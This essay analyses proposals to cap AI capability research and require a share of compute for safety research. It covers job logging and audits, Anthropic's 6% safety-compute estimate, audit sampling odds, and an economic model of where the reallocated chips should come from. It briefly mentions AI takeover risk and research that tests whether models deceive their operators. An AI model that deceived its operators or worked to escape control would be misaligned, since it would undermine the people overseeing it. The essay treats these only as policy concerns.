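In their November proposal, Dean and Larsen first want each company to log every computing job, including who ran it, which chips and data it used, and how long it ran. The company would sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The auditors that companies are hiring under the White House Accord might later take on this work. Once outsiders could trust the figures, companies or governments could limit capability research.

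| Use of compute | Without a limit | With capability research cut to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer work that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A cap on capability research does not require a minimum amount of safety research, and in this example most of the compute it frees goes to customers. Even so, non-capability research rises from about 6% of all research compute to about 35%, slightly more than the third that Bengio and colleagues asked for. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use the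 time to negotiate stronger rules.

Anthropic has discussed such measures but has not adopted a binding share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that the company's examples included reserving compute for safety and limiting the share that AI research agents can use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed legislation with "speed limits" on AI that improves itself.

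### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that safety work took about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July. Within the part of that research led by AI, the safety share was about 12%.

Anthropic used an automated classifier to sort the computing work into categories. According to IT之家, the company calls the 6% conservative because it excludes work that advanced both safety and capabilities. It also excludes the compute used to run safety classifiers, which check for dangerous uses of Anthropic's models. That exclusion seems right for a research duty, because running a classifier is a safety measure but not research. Excluding all the mixed work is more debatable.

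One week is a short sample for a company whose computing needs change as it starts and finishes large training runs. If capability research doubled for a month while safety research stayed the same, the safety share would fall from 6% to about 3%. A mandate should therefore use an average over a quarter or a year.

Outsiders can't yet reproduce the result. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, explains that a check would require Anthropic to publish its category definitions and let someone rerun the classifier on a random sample of the work. The company plans to give independent evaluators broad access to its systems, and Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it has begun working with them. These evaluators could test the classifier on jobs that people had already sorted by hand.

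Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so 6% of compute may represent more than 6% of the company's effort. This is a fair objection to judging the company by that figure. It also suggests a problem with compute mandates in general, because a team that can do useful work on a few chips would have to find a use for the rest of the compute it was required to use.

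### What a 25% share would move

Suppose a developer has the equivalent of 100,000 identical chips. It uses 70,000 for research, close to the proportion in Dean and Larsen's example, and the other 30,000 mainly for customers. If safety research gets 6% of the research chips, as at Anthropic, it has 4,200. A law then requires 25%, and the developer takes the extra chips from capability research.

| | Now | 25% of research compute | 25% of all compute |
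|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 4,200 chips | 17,500 chips | 25,000 chips |
| Capability research | 65,800 chips | 52,500 chips | 45,000 chips |
| Customers and other uses | 30,000 chips | 30,000 chips | 30,000 chips |
| Chips moved | – | 13,300 | 20,800 |
| Speed of capability research | 100% | 89% | 83% |

The last row uses Gan's assumption that speed varies with the square root of compute. The broader base moves over 50% more chips than the narrower one.

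The developer could take the chips from customers instead. With the broader base, it would still need 20,800 chips, or 69% of what customers and other uses now have. With the research base, it would need about 17,700 rather than 13,300, because adding safety research without cutting capability research makes the base larger.

A research duty is easier to audit if it is set as a share of all compute rather than research compute alone. Officials only have to decide which work is safety research. If the base is research compute, they also have to separate research from serving customers, and a developer can shrink its obligation by describing research as product work. But under the broader base, a developer that doubled its service to customers would have to do more safety research even if it did no more capability research. For Google and Meta, the law would also need to exclude chips that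 run search or advertising.

Under either base, safety researchers would have to put much more compute to use very quickly. On the research base, their compute would rise to about 4.2 times its present level. If safety research followed Tadepalli's formula and the number of researchers stayed the same, their output would rise by only about 90%. A gradual increase would give the company time to hire people and plan useful experiments.

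### Telling safety research from capability research

To enforce a safety research duty set as a share of compute, a regulator would have to know what the computing is for, whereas an energy regulator can meter a factory's gas without knowing what the factory makes. One piece of work can also have two purposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research and then helped turn language models into commercial chatbots.

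A legislature could write a rule that assigns each kind of work to a category. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a rule that experts would apply consistently and that companies could not easily avoid by redescribing their work. They accept that no definition will accurately predict which projects make models more capable. They would count doubtful cases as capability research and largely ignore work that uses little compute.

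That caution suits a limit on capability research. Wrongly counting a safety project as capability research uses up a little of the company's allowance, while counting capability research as safety work could let the company carry on much as before. The same caution suits a minimum for safety research less well, because a company would get no credit for a method that made models both safer and more useful, which might be the kind it was most likely to adopt. The rule could push safety teams towards work with no commercial value, whether or not that work reduced the most danger.

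An auditor can look at what a project actually does and respond to methods that did not exist when the legislature wrote the rule. Dean and Larsen would have AI classify most jobs and people review some of them. Their reports would also describe about 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to compute. If a fraction *p* of the compute in that category really belonged to capability research, the chance that at least one of the 30 came from it would be

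1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰.

For *p* = 10%, the chance is 96%. For *p* = 2%, it is 45% in one report, but close to 100% over a year of fortnightly reports with fresh samples. Once the right project is chosen, someone still has to recognise from the description that it belongs in the other category, and the people best able to do so often work for the developer or its competitors.

Auditors must also check that they have seen all of a company's compute, as Lifland stresses, since an accurate account of 90% of its chips leaves the other 10% unchecked. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would be too weak if companies had strong reasons to misreport, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% for capability research might be using 21%, which would still be a large cut from 66%. But the same error would be larger than the 4%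 that the hypothetical developer spends on non-capability research. Audits could therefore enforce a cap that requires a large cut long before they were accurate enough to enforce a small safety minimum.

Requiring publication would avoid some of these judgements. Under the August proposal, compute would count towards the 25% if the company published all the code and results it produced, with limited exceptions. Auditors would check that the work had been published instead of deciding whether it was really about safety. A developer would have little reason to use this compute for capability research it wanted to keep secret, because its rivals could use the results as soon as they were published. Publication would also spread useful safety methods across the industry, much as a new wheat variety benefits every grower who pays an Australian levy.

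But a published discovery that makes models more capable can speed up every developer, including those abroad. A company might accept this if the discovery helped it sell more chips or cloud services. Some safety research is also dangerous to publish, such as a test showing how to make a model help with a biological weapon. The exceptions would have to cover such work, and somebody would have to judge each request. Finally, publication wouldn't ensure that the research was good, because a company could meet the requirement with large, harmless experiments that taught nobody anything.

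Combining the methods would work better than relying on one. A rule could list work that clearly qualifies, such as testing whether models deceive their operators, and work that clearly doesn't, such as the main training run for a new product. Auditors could then concentrate on expensive projects that are on neither list. Developers would normally have to publish their results to get credit, but dangerous results would be reviewed confidentially instead.

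### Should customers or capability research give up the chips?

Gan asks whether customers or capability research should give up compute if a regulator wants to reduce the chance of catastrophe with the smallest loss of services. Economists usually ask who pays for a levy in money.

His model follows one developer during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top experts. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The regulator can reduce the services customers would otherwise have received in that period by at most 11.5%. It also cannot delay any level of capability by more than 12 months, a limit that represents the threat of a rival catching up.

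The danger at any moment is

(*h* + *k* × *v*) × *e*^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the monthly danger of having a model as capable as the current one, *k* is the danger of each further step in capability, *v* is the speed of progress and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the danger. Slower progress leaves more time to build safety knowledge before each step, but it also adds months of exposure to *h*.

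Safety knowledge grows in proportion to

½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%),

where *s* is the safety share. Half of the learning at the starting share of 5% would happen without any dedicated compute, for example because the company studies models already in use. If customers provide all the extra compute at a constant rate, they can raise the safety share to 14.8% within the limit on lost services. That nearly triples safety compute but speeds up learning by only 36%.

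If the chips come from customers, they get less service for 18 months and progress continues on schedule. Taking the chips from capability research instead delays both better AI models and the end of the takeoff period. In the model, capability research stops after that period and its chips become available to customers, so how much the later end matters depends on how many of those chips customers could use.

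Gan calls the break-even point the funding threshold, which is 63.5% of all compute under his starting assumptions. If customers could use more than that after the takeoff period, the extra safety compute should come from their share. Otherwise, capability research should contribute too. If customers could use everything except the 5% used for safety, taking chips from them would remove about 35% more danger per unit of lost service than taking chips from capability research. If they could use no more than their original 45%, taking chips from capability research would remove about 32% more than taking them from customers.

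The answer depends on how the developer uses its chips at the start. Once capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, it becomes the cheaper source of compute even if customers could use everything it released, because a large research programme loses little speed when it gives up one percentage point. Gan thinks one developer is already past this threshold, because at least 73% of its compute spending did not serve paying customers, but that figure includes free users and safety research. Dean and Larsen's hypothetical developer spends 64% on capability research before counting customer work used for training, which is almost exactly the threshold. Nobody can tell which side a real developer is on without the kind of disclosure Dean and Larsen propose.

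Capability research should also contribute more if its pace depends little on compute, or if much safety learning happens without dedicated chips. It should also contribute more if society will accept a larger loss of services, because customers value each remaining chip more as they lose others. If they can lose 34.5% of services instead of 11.5%, the threshold rises above 100%, so capability research is the better source no matter how much customers could use later. The length of the takeoff period makes little difference.

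For a modest increase in safety research, it hardly matters whether the chips come only from customers or partly from capability research. Within the 11.5% limit, taking them all from customers lowered the probability of catastrophe almost as much as the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research, with a difference of less than one percentage point. Gan also finds that fixing a constant share in advance has little downside, even before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, which supports writing a percentage into law. The exception is when safety work also advances capabilities, because the share then has unintended side effects.

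The model's risk figures are assumptions. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from an example by the AI Futures Project, and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance to 40%. The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period and that the regulator can see and enforce every use of compute. The developer has no aims of its own, so it never resists the regulator.

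### How these shares compare with energy duties

Energy mandates usually take about 1% of revenue or less. To compare them with compute shares, suppose a developer spends $10 billion on compute in a quarter and has revenue of $17 billion, close to Anthropic's figures for the third quarter of 2026. As in the earlier example, 70% of compute goes to research.

| Requirement | Cost in the quarter | Share of revenue |
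|---|---|---|
| 1% of revenue | $170 million | 1% |
| 6% of research compute | $420 million | 2.5% |
| 25% of research compute | $1.75 billion | 10% |
| A third of research compute | $2.33 billion | 14% |
| 25% of all compute | $2.5 billion | 15% |

If Anthropic's 6% is typical of its year, the company already spends more than twice as much on safety compute, excluding staff pay, as a 1% revenue duty would require. A law that copied the energy rate would probably change nothing at Anthropic, though it might affect a developer that did much less. The proposals for a quarter or a third would cost 10 to 15 times as much as the energy rate.

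These proposals look less extreme compared with AI developers' total research spending. The developer in the example spends 41% of its revenue on compute for research alone, so a 25% share would make it redirect part of a research programme it already funds. An energy duty mostly creates research that would not otherwise exist, because utilities do so little on their own. The AI developer might not spend more, but it would lose the use of those chips for capability research or customers.

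The share of revenue needed to pay for a given share of compute also changes quickly, because Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its spending on compute. On the same assumptions, 25% of research compute would have cost about a quarter of the company's revenue in 2025, compared with a tenth in 2026.
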